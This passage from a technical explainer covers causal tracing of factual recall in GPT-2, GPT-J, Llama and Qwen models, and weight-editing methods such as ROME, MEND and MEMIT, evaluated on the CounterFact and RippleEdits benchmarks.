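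Corrupting the token after the subject as well left the pattern much the same, as did using noise shaped to match the mean and covariance of real embeddings. Noise with a third of the usual standard deviation had too little effect to trace. All of these variants use random noise, so they do not test what happens when the prompt names a different real subject.

### Separating MLPs from attention

Restoring the whole hidden state after layer 15 cannot show whether MLPs or attention supplied the useful part. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, separately restoring the MLP outputs and the attention outputs (m(l) and a(l) in the update rule).

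Restoring one of these outputs at a time had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers instead, from four before the plotted layer to five after it. At the last subject token, the effect then peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 for attention. At the end of the prompt, attention had the larger effect, which peaked in a window centred on layer 32. The 8.7-point effect comes from restoring one vector and the 6.6-point effect from restoring ten, so the two are not directly comparable.

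A further experiment tested whether the early site depends on MLPs after the restored state. Meng and colleagues first recorded the MLP outputs at the subject token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean hidden state at that token as before, but held the MLP outputs there at their recorded values. The clean state could still influence the answer through attention and the residual stream, but it could no longer change the MLP outputs at that token.

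With the MLPs severed in this way, clean states from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. The lower states apparently contained the identity of the subject but still needed MLPs to turn it into something useful for the answer, whereas the higher states had already been through that step. Severing attention produced no such transition, even though a state restored early has more attention modules after it to lose, just as it has more MLPs. The number of severed modules alone is therefore unlikely to explain the transition. This is the study's best evidence for a special role for MLPs, stronger than the comparison between 6.6 and 1.6.

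Meng and colleagues used these results to propose the localized factual association hypothesis. In this hypothesis, middle-layer MLPs respond to the subject at its last token by adding properties of it to the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. For the Space Needle, the MLPs would add "Seattle" at "Needle", and attention would carry it to "downtown". They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact. Tracing alone can't test this claim, because restoring ten layers together gives little information about any one of them.

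### GPT-2 Medium to GPT-NeoX-20B

In an appendix, Meng and colleagues traced GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. For the two EleutherAI models, they reused the GPT-2 XL prompts, dropped those that the larger model answered differently, and adjusted the noise to the size of the embeddings (0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX-20B).

The early site at the last subject token appeared in every model, with a large contribution from MLPs, and attention again dominated at the end of the prompt. The layers with the strongest effects differed between models. In GPT-NeoX-20B, restoring hidden states at earlier tokens tended to lower the probability of the correct answer slightly, whereas in GPT-2 it had little effect. The comparisons appear only as plots, without a table of peak effects or peak layers, so readers can see that the pattern recurs but not precisely how far it moves across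 layers or whether it strengthens with model size.

Attention in the first few layers at the last subject token also stood out more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B than in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention may store more of the facts in these models, or that a shallower model may have to gather the words of a name within one or two layers. The second explanation is plausible for GPT-J but less so for GPT-NeoX-20B, which has only four fewer layers than GPT-2 XL. The parallel layers in both models might also matter, because they delay the MLPs' use of what attention has gathered.

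The restoration window is another difficulty because it probably covered a very different share of each network. Meng and colleagues describe a ten-layer window for GPT-2 XL, and for the other models they mention changes to the noise but none to the window, so they probably used ten layers throughout.

| Model | Layers | Share covered by a ten-layer window |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 42% |
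| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 28% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 21% |
| GPT-J | 28 | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | 23% |

A window that covers more of the network restores more of the computation, which could make the MLP effect look larger, and it blurs the location of the peak. It is therefore hard to compare the strength of the MLP effect in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. The traces for the early site don't have this problem, because they restored a single hidden state in every model.

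### Replacing the subject instead of adding noise

Random noise produces embeddings unlike any that occurred during the model's training. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise with substituting another real subject. For example, the clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", a change much closer to Vig and colleagues' swap of "nurse" and "man". They built 145 pairs of factual prompts with matching token counts and restored MLP outputs at the last subject token.

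With noise and a five-layer window, GPT-2 XL had a clear peak around layer 16, as in the original traces. Replacing the subject instead of adding noise almost eliminated the peak. Across window sizes, the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement. In GPT-2 Large, the effects were also more concentrated with noise.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After noise was added to the second "John", they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. This alone isn't strong evidence of disruption, since a working model that couldn't read the second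 "John" would have no reason to prefer either name. Stronger evidence came from restoring the heads that normally guide this choice, which recovered the full preference for the correct name when the second "John" had been replaced, but only about half of it after noise.

Replacement also changes what the trace can detect. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous structures in European capitals, so restoring MLP outputs that supply this shared information would have little effect. The trace would mainly detect information that distinguishes Paris from Rome. Noise removes both kinds of information, which might be another reason for the larger peak. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results with noise are illusory, and on arithmetic problems in GPT-J they found sharper peaks with replacement instead.

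They also compared two measures of success, the probability of the correct answer and the logit difference (the logit of the correct answer minus that of a particular wrong one, such as "Rome"). For each measure, they summed the MLP effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the sum for the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption in GPT-2 XL | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
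|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise was used to corrupt the input and the logit difference to measure the effect, the middle tokens of the subject mattered more in total than the last one. The same tendency appeared in GPT-J, where measuring probability instead again made the last subject token more prominent.

Some of this difference may come from the softmax. If there are only two possible answers, adding 2 to the correct answer's logit raises its probability by 11 percentage points when it starts at 2%, but by 38 points when it starts at 50%. The same contribution therefore looks more than three times as large in the second case, which would exaggerate the strongest part of a trace.

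Finally, Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a window of neighbouring MLP layers together with restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. With noise and probability, the settings closest to the original study, the peak from restoring the layers together was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The middle layers of GPT-2 XL showed at most a weak peak when restored one at a time. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or restoring several at once may keep out more of the corrupted information.

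All of these tests restored MLP outputs. They weaken the claim that factual recall is concentrated in a narrow band of MLPs, but they don't directly challenge the 8.7-point effect of a single hidden state or the severing experiment. Zhang and Nanda's largest model was GPT-J, so they did not check the GPT-NeoX-20B traces.

### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

Mor Geva, who had led the study of MLPs as key-value memories, and colleagues used different interventions to study factual recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings et al., 2023). They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each from Meng and colleagues' dataset. They blocked parts of the computation and left the prompt intact, so their results do not depend on the choice of corruption.

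One experiment blocked the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. The block covered nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL and five of GPT-J, or 19% and 18% of the layers, so the windows in this experiment are comparable.

For a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers. In both models, the last token thus seems to collect the relation ("is owned by") before information about the subject.

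Geva and colleagues then looked at what the hidden state at the subject's last token contains by the time its information moves. They decoded it with the logit lens, took the top 50 tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. After layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the network to nearly 50% in both models.

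To find the source of these associations, they set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs at that token to zero. In GPT-2 XL, doing this in the early layers reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. The 88% figure should be treated with some caution because the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output on any task, as Zhang and Nanda note. A gentler test supports the same account. When the group gave later attention layers the subject's hidden state from an early layer, attention produced the correct answer up to 50% less often. Doing the same with the other words had a smaller effect. The model evidently has to process the subject more than the rest of the prompt before it can use it.

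Their account differs most from that of Meng and colleagues in the last step. When they decoded the subject's hidden state, the correct answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. Yet for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, the model's answer was the top token in the attention output of at least one layer at the end of the prompt. The same was true of MLP outputs for 31.3% of prompts. Attention therefore seems to select one property from many instead of copying an answer that is already prominent.

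Some attention heads may themselves contain factual associations. Geva and colleagues multiplied the embeddings of subject tokens by the matrices that determine what a head copies, and decoded the results. Among cases where attention produced the answer, they found a head that mapped a subject token to the answer within its top ten tokens in 30.2% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 39.3% for GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The calculation is only an approximation because it uses raw embeddings instead of the hidden states that the heads actually receive.

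In this account, when a prompt asks who owns Beats Music, early MLPs add many associations to the representation of "Music", information that the question is about an owner moves to the end of the prompt, and attention extracts "Apple". The account agrees with the original hypothesis that the last subject token and MLPs are important, and supports both points in a 6-billion-parameter model without using noise. But it places the MLPs' contribution in a wider range of layers and attributes to attention part of the role that the original hypothesis gave to MLPs.

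### Llama and Qwen models

GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B are fairly closely related. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Some were versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further on the outputs of its R1 model. The evaluation used 100 facts that the model predicted correctly.

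The Llama traces resembled those of GPT-2 XL, with early MLPs mattering most at the last subject token. In Qwen and its DeepSeek versions, early attention also had large effects, and in the smallest of these models it stood out more than the MLPs. The DeepSeek version of Llama 8B showed the same pattern as Llama, so the difference seems to come from the original models and persist through further training.

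Choe and colleagues next applied a severing test, aimed at the layers where the effects were most concentrated. It gave a different answer.

| Model | Fall in indirect effect, MLP severed | Fall in indirect effect, attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.5% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 83.6% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 83.6% | −0.1% |

By this test, MLPs matter far more than attention in all four models, and attention matters least in the two where it was prominent in the restoration test. Choe and colleagues argue that severing attention in one place doesn't suppress its effect, because the information can take other routes. In a third test, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Removing early attention substantially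 lowered this count in Qwen, and they concluded that Qwen stores much of its factual knowledge in early attention.

That conclusion is stronger than the results justify. Early attention may only combine the words of a name, so that the MLPs at "Needle" can recognise the Space Needle rather than some other needle. Restoring early attention's output would then help a great deal because it supplies the full name, and removing that output would leave the MLPs without a subject to look up. Severing early attention after the name is complete would have little effect, as in the table. Qwen's MLPs could then still hold the facts, and Qwen would differ from GPT-2 mainly in how early or how abruptly it combines the words of a name.

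The other models don't divide neatly by family either. GPT-2 Large had strong early attention effects, but the other GPT-2 models did not. Llama 3.2 3B had no clear attention effect in the restoration test but depended on early attention in the third test, and the 7B DeepSeek version of Qwen gave inconsistent results. GPT-2 small, GPT-2 Medium and Llama 3.2 3B have only 12, 24 and 28 layers, yet none had the early attention effect when Choe and colleagues restored hidden activations. This is evidence against Meng and colleagues' suggestion that having few layers causes the effect.

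Choe and colleagues considered differences in architecture and in how each tokenizer splits the subject, but regard the cause as unclear. Testing subjects that consist of a single token could help show whether early attention stores facts or assembles the subject's name. A single-token name has no earlier parts to collect, so early attention should lose most of its importance if it assembles names, and keep it if it stores facts.

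## Rewriting a single fact in the weights

Causal tracing changes hidden states but not weights, so it can't directly test where a fact is stored. Meng and colleagues therefore also edited the weights, using a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). If a middle MLP layer can store facts about a subject, a small change to that layer's weights should be enough to make the model say the Space Needle is in Paris and place it there in other sentences too.

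### The MLP matrix as a memory

ROME edits one MLP layer's second matrix, W, which turns neuron activations back into a vector for the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a linear associative memory, an idea from 1972 in which one matrix stores many pairs of vectors, whereas Geva and colleagues had treated each neuron as a separate memory. Each pair consists of a key, the full pattern of neuron activations for a token, and a value, the vector that W produces from that key.

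Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the values as the columns of V. The matrix that maps keys to values with the least squared error satisfies

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

To add a new pair (k, v), ROME looks for a matrix Ŵ that fits the old pairs as well as possible but maps the new key exactly to the new value:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v

The standard way to solve this introduces a vector Λ that enforces the constraint, which gives

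Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes V. Writing C for K Kᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W) C = Λkᵀ, and so

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k and requiring the result to be v gives the remaining unknown:

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The update is called "rank one" because it is a column vector times a row vector. In GPT-2 XL, it changes a matrix of about 10 million entries using 8,000 numbers. Because V has dropped out, the experimenter doesn't need to know what the layer already stores. C records how often neurons are active together, and Meng and colleagues estimated it once from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

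The derivation assumes that training left W as the least-squares solution for its keys and values, which is probably not exactly true. But the formula also minimises the total squared change in the layer's output on the old keys, so the edit is reasonable even if the assumption fails.

### A two-neuron example

Take an invented layer with two neurons and two outputs. The first output pushes the model toward "Seattle" and the second toward "Paris". With a semicolon between rows, let

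W = [2 1; 0 1]

and let the key for the Space Needle be k = (1, 1). The layer's output is Wk = (3, 1), which favours Seattle. The new value should be v = (1, 3), so the difference to make up is v − Wk = (−2, 2).

Suppose that in ordinary text the key (1, 0) occurs four times for each occurrence of (0, 1). Then

C = [4 0; 0 1] and C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1)

The denominator of Λ is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so Λ = (−1.6, 1.6). The update and the new matrix are

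Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ = [−0.4 −1.6; 0.4 1.6]

Ŵ = [1.6 −0.6; 0.4 2.6]

The last column of the table shows what would happen if the edit ignored C and used k in place of C⁻¹k.

| Key | Output before | Output after ROME's update | Output if C is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the Space Needle | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0), common | (2, 0) | (1.6, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), rare | (1, 1) | (−0.6, 2.6) | (0, 2) |

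Both updates insert the new fact. ROME's update only slightly changes the output for the common key, which still favours Seattle, but changes the output for the rare key more. Its total squared change over the five old keys is 6.4, compared with 10 for the other update.

An edit can also harm other subjects, and those whose keys resemble the edited subject's key are most at risk. An old key k′ receives a fraction of the intended change equal to (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k). In the example, this is 20% for the common key and 80% for the rare one. A real layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, which leaves far more room to keep subjects apart.

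### Choosing the key and the value

Guided by their tracing results, Meng and colleagues used the neuron activations at the last token of the subject as the key. These activations vary with the preceding text, so they averaged them over 20 random prefixes. Without any prefix, the overall score on their benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

The value takes more work because nobody knows in advance which vector means "is in Paris". ROME finds one by gradient descent, with the weights frozen. It treats the layer's output at the last subject token as a free vector z and adjusts it for up to 20 steps to reduce

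−log P(new answer | prompt) + KL divergence on "[subject] is a"

The first term makes "Paris" likely. The second penalises changes in how the model continues a phrase like "Space Needle is a", and is meant to stop the model from describing the tower as something else. Meng and colleagues call that failure essence drift. For example, after a different editing method changed Liberty Island's location to Scotland, GPT-2 XL described the island as a university campus.

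Because the key depends only on the subject and the relation affects only the value, the edited layer produces roughly the same new vector whenever "Space Needle" appears, whether the prompt asks about its city or its height. The second term gives only partial protection because it covers a single phrase.

This design also explains why an edit works in only one direction. The prompt "The Space Needle is in" produces the edited key, but "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the" doesn't mention the Space Needle, so it needs a separate edit.

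Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, where the MLP effect in their traces was centred, and layer 5 of GPT-J, counting from zero. An edit took about 2 seconds on GPT-2 XL. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), the group's follow-up on editing many facts at once, reports about 4 seconds on GPT-J.

### The CounterFact benchmark

Earlier work mostly tested editing on zsRE, a question-answering dataset. On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer the top prediction for 99.8% of zsRE edits, but plain fine-tuning (further training on the new fact) reached 99.6%. The benchmark's check for damage was also insensitive. It tests a random unrelated fact, and every editing method scored between 23% and 25%, about the same as the unedited model.

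Meng and colleagues built CounterFact as a harder test. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement to which the model initially assigns a low probability. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two rephrased prompts and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, which are other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society. Meng and colleagues chose neighbours that share the original answer because an edit is more likely to spill over to them.

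Meng and colleagues used the same three main scores here as for the knowledge-neuron edits. Efficacy is how often the new answer is more probable than the true one on the edited prompt, paraphrase is the same measure on rephrased prompts, and neighbourhood is how often the true answer is still more probable for neighbouring subjects. The overall score is their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/E + 1/P + 1/N), which is low if any of the three is low. Each test compares only two answers, so an edit can pass even if the model's top prediction is a third.

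### MEND

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) edited models of this size before ROME. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, they describe MEND, a set of small networks that learn to edit a larger one. They make no claim about where facts are stored. A single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example tends to overfit and to change unrelated answers, so MEND learns to convert the fine-tuning gradient into a better update.

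The difficulty is size. A weight matrix with d rows and d columns has d² gradient entries, and even a simple linear map from these to a rank-one edit needs 2d³ parameters. With d near 10,000, as in the largest models of the time, that is 2 trillion. But the gradient from one token is itself a column times a row, δuᵀ, where u is the input to the matrix and δ is the gradient at its output. MEND's networks read these two vectors, 2d numbers in all, and return two new ones:

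W̃ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ

where α is a learned step size and the vectors with tildes are the networks' outputs. ROME's update has the same form for one token, except that a formula supplies the row vector where MEND learns it.

Each step of MEND's training uses an edit, a rephrasing of it and an unrelated input. The loss rewards the edited model for answering the rephrased question correctly and penalises changes in its output on the unrelated input. Mitchell and colleagues could train MEND on a single GPU in less than a day, even for models above 10 billion parameters. They report that no other editor they tried worked consistently on the largest GPT and T5 models. Once trained, MEND is much faster than ROME, taking around a tenth of a second per edit on GPT-2 XL.

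### ROME's results from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-J

Meng and colleagues ran CounterFact on four models. The table compares ROME with constrained fine-tuning, which trains one layer on the new fact but limits how much any weight can change.

| Model | Parameters | No edit | Constrained fine-tuning | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345M | 33.4 | 68.0 | 87.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 32.8 | 71.2 | 88.2 |
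| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 30.5 | 66.9 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J | 6B | 23.6 | 68.7 | 91.5 |

ROME's overall score is slightly higher in GPT-J than in GPT-2 XL because GPT-J has a higher neighbourhood score before editing (83.0% compared with 78.1%) and ROME does better on paraphrases there (99.1% compared with 96.4%). This doesn't show that edits are cleaner in the larger model, since ROME lowers the neighbourhood score by 4.1 points in GPT-J and 2.7 in GPT-2 XL. The GPT-J figures are also less precise, because that test used only 2,000 records, compared with 7,500 for GPT-2 XL. The results do show that the method, designed on GPT-2 XL, still works in a model four times as large with parallel layers and rotary encoding.

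| Method on GPT-J | Overall | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.6 | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% | 621.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 25.5 | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% | 387.8 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 68.7 | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% | 622.8 |
| MEND | 63.2 | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% | 620.5 |
| ROME | 91.5 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% | 620.1 |

On GPT-J, plain fine-tuning inserts the fact and its paraphrases almost perfectly, but leaves only 10.3% of neighbouring facts intact. It also damages the model's writing. After an edit that made the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, GPT-J wrote that his parents were from "Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt" and kept repeating the word. The same baseline scored 65.1 on GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues used trials on 50 records to choose which layer to train, picking layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J, so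 the poor result on GPT-J may partly reflect the settings.

Constrained fine-tuning, by contrast, protects the neighbours but often fails when the prompt is reworded. MEND does only moderately well on both. The version in the table was trained on general text, but training it on CounterFact instead lowered its neighbourhood score on GPT-2 XL to 5.5%. MEND's training penalises changes on randomly chosen inputs, which would do little to protect close neighbours.

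Fluency here measures how varied the word sequences in the generated text are, and by this measure ROME does almost no harm. Fifteen volunteers compared text from GPT-2 XL after 50 edits with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. The automatic fluency scores for the two methods on that model were 621.9 and 621.4, so they did not reflect the difference that readers found. Meng and colleagues did not repeat the human test on GPT-J.

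Some of the generated text suggests that an edit does more than swap one word. After ROME edited the models to place Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that it was near Loch Lomond, and GPT-J surrounded it with "the historic castle of Edinburgh" and a golf course. Editing attention weights in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL had a shallower effect. The model repeated that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome when given the original prompt, but still called it a symbol of France when asked what it was.

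### Whether causal tracing predicts where to edit

Meng and colleagues also used ROME to check their tracing results. They edited GPT-2 XL at many combinations of layer and token. The edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, where the traces had shown the largest effects. They concluded that they understood where facts are stored as well as how. *But is it really in Rome?*, a forum post about the method, also cautiously offers successful interventions as extra support for causal tracing.

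That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit for individual facts. If it does, the best layer should differ between a fact whose trace peaks at layer 17 and one whose trace peaks at layer 5.

They tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact they traced the MLP outputs, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and recorded the largest effect at each layer as a fraction of the probability that the noise had removed. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, one at a time, and measured success with a rewrite score:

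(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

Here P is the probability of the false answer. The score is 1 if the edit makes that answer certain and 0 if it has no effect.

Finally, they fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect at that layer, or from both. The layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores (R²), the tracing effect alone for 1.6%, and the two together for 94.8%. At layer 6 (counting from one), ROME's default, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was near zero.

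These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 0.947 probably reflects the difference between the last layer and all the others. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation left for tracing to predict. Paraphrase scores are a better test because the choice of layer explains much less of their variation. For those scores, layer alone gave an R² of 0.279, tracing alone 0.001, and both together 0.303, so tracing adds more than it did for rewrite scores, but still very little.

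Hase and colleagues considered whether inserting a false fact was the wrong task to compare with tracing, since a fact's location might matter more for, say, erasing it. They tried four other tasks, and the table gives ROME's R² values for all five.

| Task | Aim of the edit | Layer | Tracing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer likely | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noised | 0.294 | 0.017 | 0.310 |
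| Fact erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 0.857 | 0.019 | 0.858 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 0.880 | 0.020 | 0.880 |
| Fact forcing | Make the true answer likely despite noise on the subject | 0.422 | 0.004 | 0.425 |

Across all tasks and editing methods, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. That maximum came from fact forcing, the task designed to resemble causal tracing most closely, with constrained fine-tuning of five layers. Even then, ignoring the trace and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better.

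The result also held when tracing used a ten-layer window, measured effects only at the last subject token, or set hidden activations to zero instead of restoring them. It held on zsRE and in GPT-2 XL as well. Tracing added only 0.2 points even for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, which counts against the explanation that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit affects part of the fact.

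### What the result refutes

The experiments show that a fact's trace does not indicate which MLP layer to edit. ROME can rewrite a fact at layers where the trace shows little effect, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. This undermines a common argument in the field, in which researchers locate a behaviour in a component, edit that component, and treat the successful edit as confirmation.

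ROME does work better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens, as the traces suggested, and Hase and colleagues accept this. They also still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to find where a model's hidden states carry factual information, but they think where to intervene is a different question.

Despite the dispute, this result fits Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that any middle MLP layer can store any fact. If that is true, an edit should succeed at any of those layers, whichever ones originally held the fact, and the strength of the trace for a particular fact should not matter much. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. An edit to one layer can then override what the others contribute.

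The conjecture doesn't fully account for the findings. It concerns the middle layers, but rewriting worked from the first layer of GPT-J to the 25th of 28. The two groups also disagree about how interchangeable layers are. Meng's group cites a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that layers can change places with little effect, while Hase's group cites the same study as evidence that swapping them arbitrarily does great damage. The conjecture is also hard to reconcile with the claim that successful edits confirmed where facts are stored, because if a fact can go into any middle layer, putting one into layer 18 doesn't show that layer 18 held the original.

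The rewrite score also leaves out some kinds of damage. Hase and colleagues measured how much each edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject and found that edits to later layers usually disturbed it less, the reverse of the pattern for their other measures. Including this measure in the overall score reduced the differences between layers and moved the best ones slightly toward the middle. The best layer to edit therefore depends partly on the definition of success. The largest model they tested was GPT-J, and they caution that the result may not extend to larger ones.

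### Facts that follow from an edited fact

CounterFact tests rephrasings and neighbours, but not the other facts that should change as a result of an edit. For example, if Lionel Messi moves to a team in another country, his country of residence probably changes too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these consequences ripple effects and introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test them. It includes 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false statements about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones.

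The benchmark uses six tests. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. One test checks that the edit also applies under Prince's full name, and another checks that his real sister, Tyka Nelson, is still his sibling. The table shows average results for the other four tests on GPT-2 XL.

| Test | Example | MEND | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 39.1% | 26.5% |
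| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling | 17.0% | 37.9% |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince | 13.6% | 37.7% |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is unchanged | 34.4% | 37.6% |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded, and only questions for which the model had produced the relevant original facts before the edit, so neither failed edits nor missing background knowledge explains these low scores. The test of alternative names was the exception, with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting.

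The relation specificity result is the most troubling for ROME. After an edit, GPT-2 XL still gave the right answer to only 37.6% of questions about other properties of the same subject. CounterFact's neighbourhood score can't detect this because it uses only prompts about other subjects. The failure fits how ROME works, because the edited layer writes its new vector whenever the subject appears, whatever the question. RippleEdits is also stricter than CounterFact, because the model has to generate the right name within 20 tokens instead of giving it a higher probability than one alternative.

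Logical generalisation is weaker evidence against ROME, because inferring that Carminowe's sibling is Prince means reversing the edited fact.

Cohen and colleagues ran ROME on six models from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-NeoX-20B and found that average accuracy rose substantially with size. However, they tested each model only on questions it could handle before the edit, so the larger models faced a different and usually larger set. Scores also varied between groups of subjects. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects have many more connected facts to update.

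As a baseline, Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. Averaged over the three groups of facts, this baseline beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX-20B and by 29 on LLaMA 7B. These models can therefore infer many of the consequences of a new fact given in the prompt, so an inability to reason about it can't fully explain why weight edits fail. But for recent facts on GPT-NeoX-20B, ROME scored higher on the first compositionality test, 54.3% to 29.0%.

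In a sample of 200 cases where ROME's edits to GPT-NeoX-20B failed, the model gave its original answer in 24%, avoided answering in 40%, and produced a wrong name or unrelated text in 36%. Many of the edits must have disturbed related facts without updating them correctly.

Deciding which facts should change after an edit is difficult. Cohen and colleagues wrote logical rules by hand for 54 relations and checked only facts within two steps of the edit. They did not test, for example, whether changing the capital of France also alters the population of Poland. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) focuses on such unwanted changes and attributes them mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal representations, which may not match the connections a person would draw. Researchers were still working on the problem in June 2026, when *Revisiting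 Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) appeared.

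## Rewriting thousands of facts at once

Bringing a model up to date may mean changing thousands of facts, but ROME changes one at a time, and repeated ROME edits interfere with each other. Its matrix C, which indicates which keys the edit should disturb least, comes from ordinary Wikipedia text and stays fixed, so it contains no record of earlier edits. If a first edit used the key k₁ and a second uses k₂, the second also changes the layer's output for k₁ by

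Λ₂(C⁻¹k₂)ᵀk₁

where Λ₂ is the column vector of the second update. Each further edit adds another disturbance of this kind.

In the invented two-neuron layer, a second edit can undo the first. After the first edit, the Space Needle's key (1, 1) gave the output (1, 3), which favours Paris. Suppose the second edit links another landmark, with key (0, 1), to Seattle through the value (3, 1). ROME inserts the new link exactly, but the Space Needle's output becomes (4.6, 1.4), which favours Seattle again.

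### How MEMIT writes a batch

MEMIT, the method that Meng's group introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* in October 2022, solves for all the new facts together. Put the old keys and values in the columns of K₀ and V₀, and the new ones in K₁ and V₁. MEMIT looks for the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖²

As in ROME, the derivation assumes that the original matrix satisfies WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. At the minimum,

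(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

and subtracting the first equation from the second gives

Δ = R K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

R is the gap between what the layer should output for each new key and what it outputs now. C₀, which stands in for K₀K₀ᵀ, is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of text, multiplied by a number λ that sets the weight of the old associations. ROME forces the new fact to fit exactly, whereas MEMIT allows a small error on every fact, old or new.

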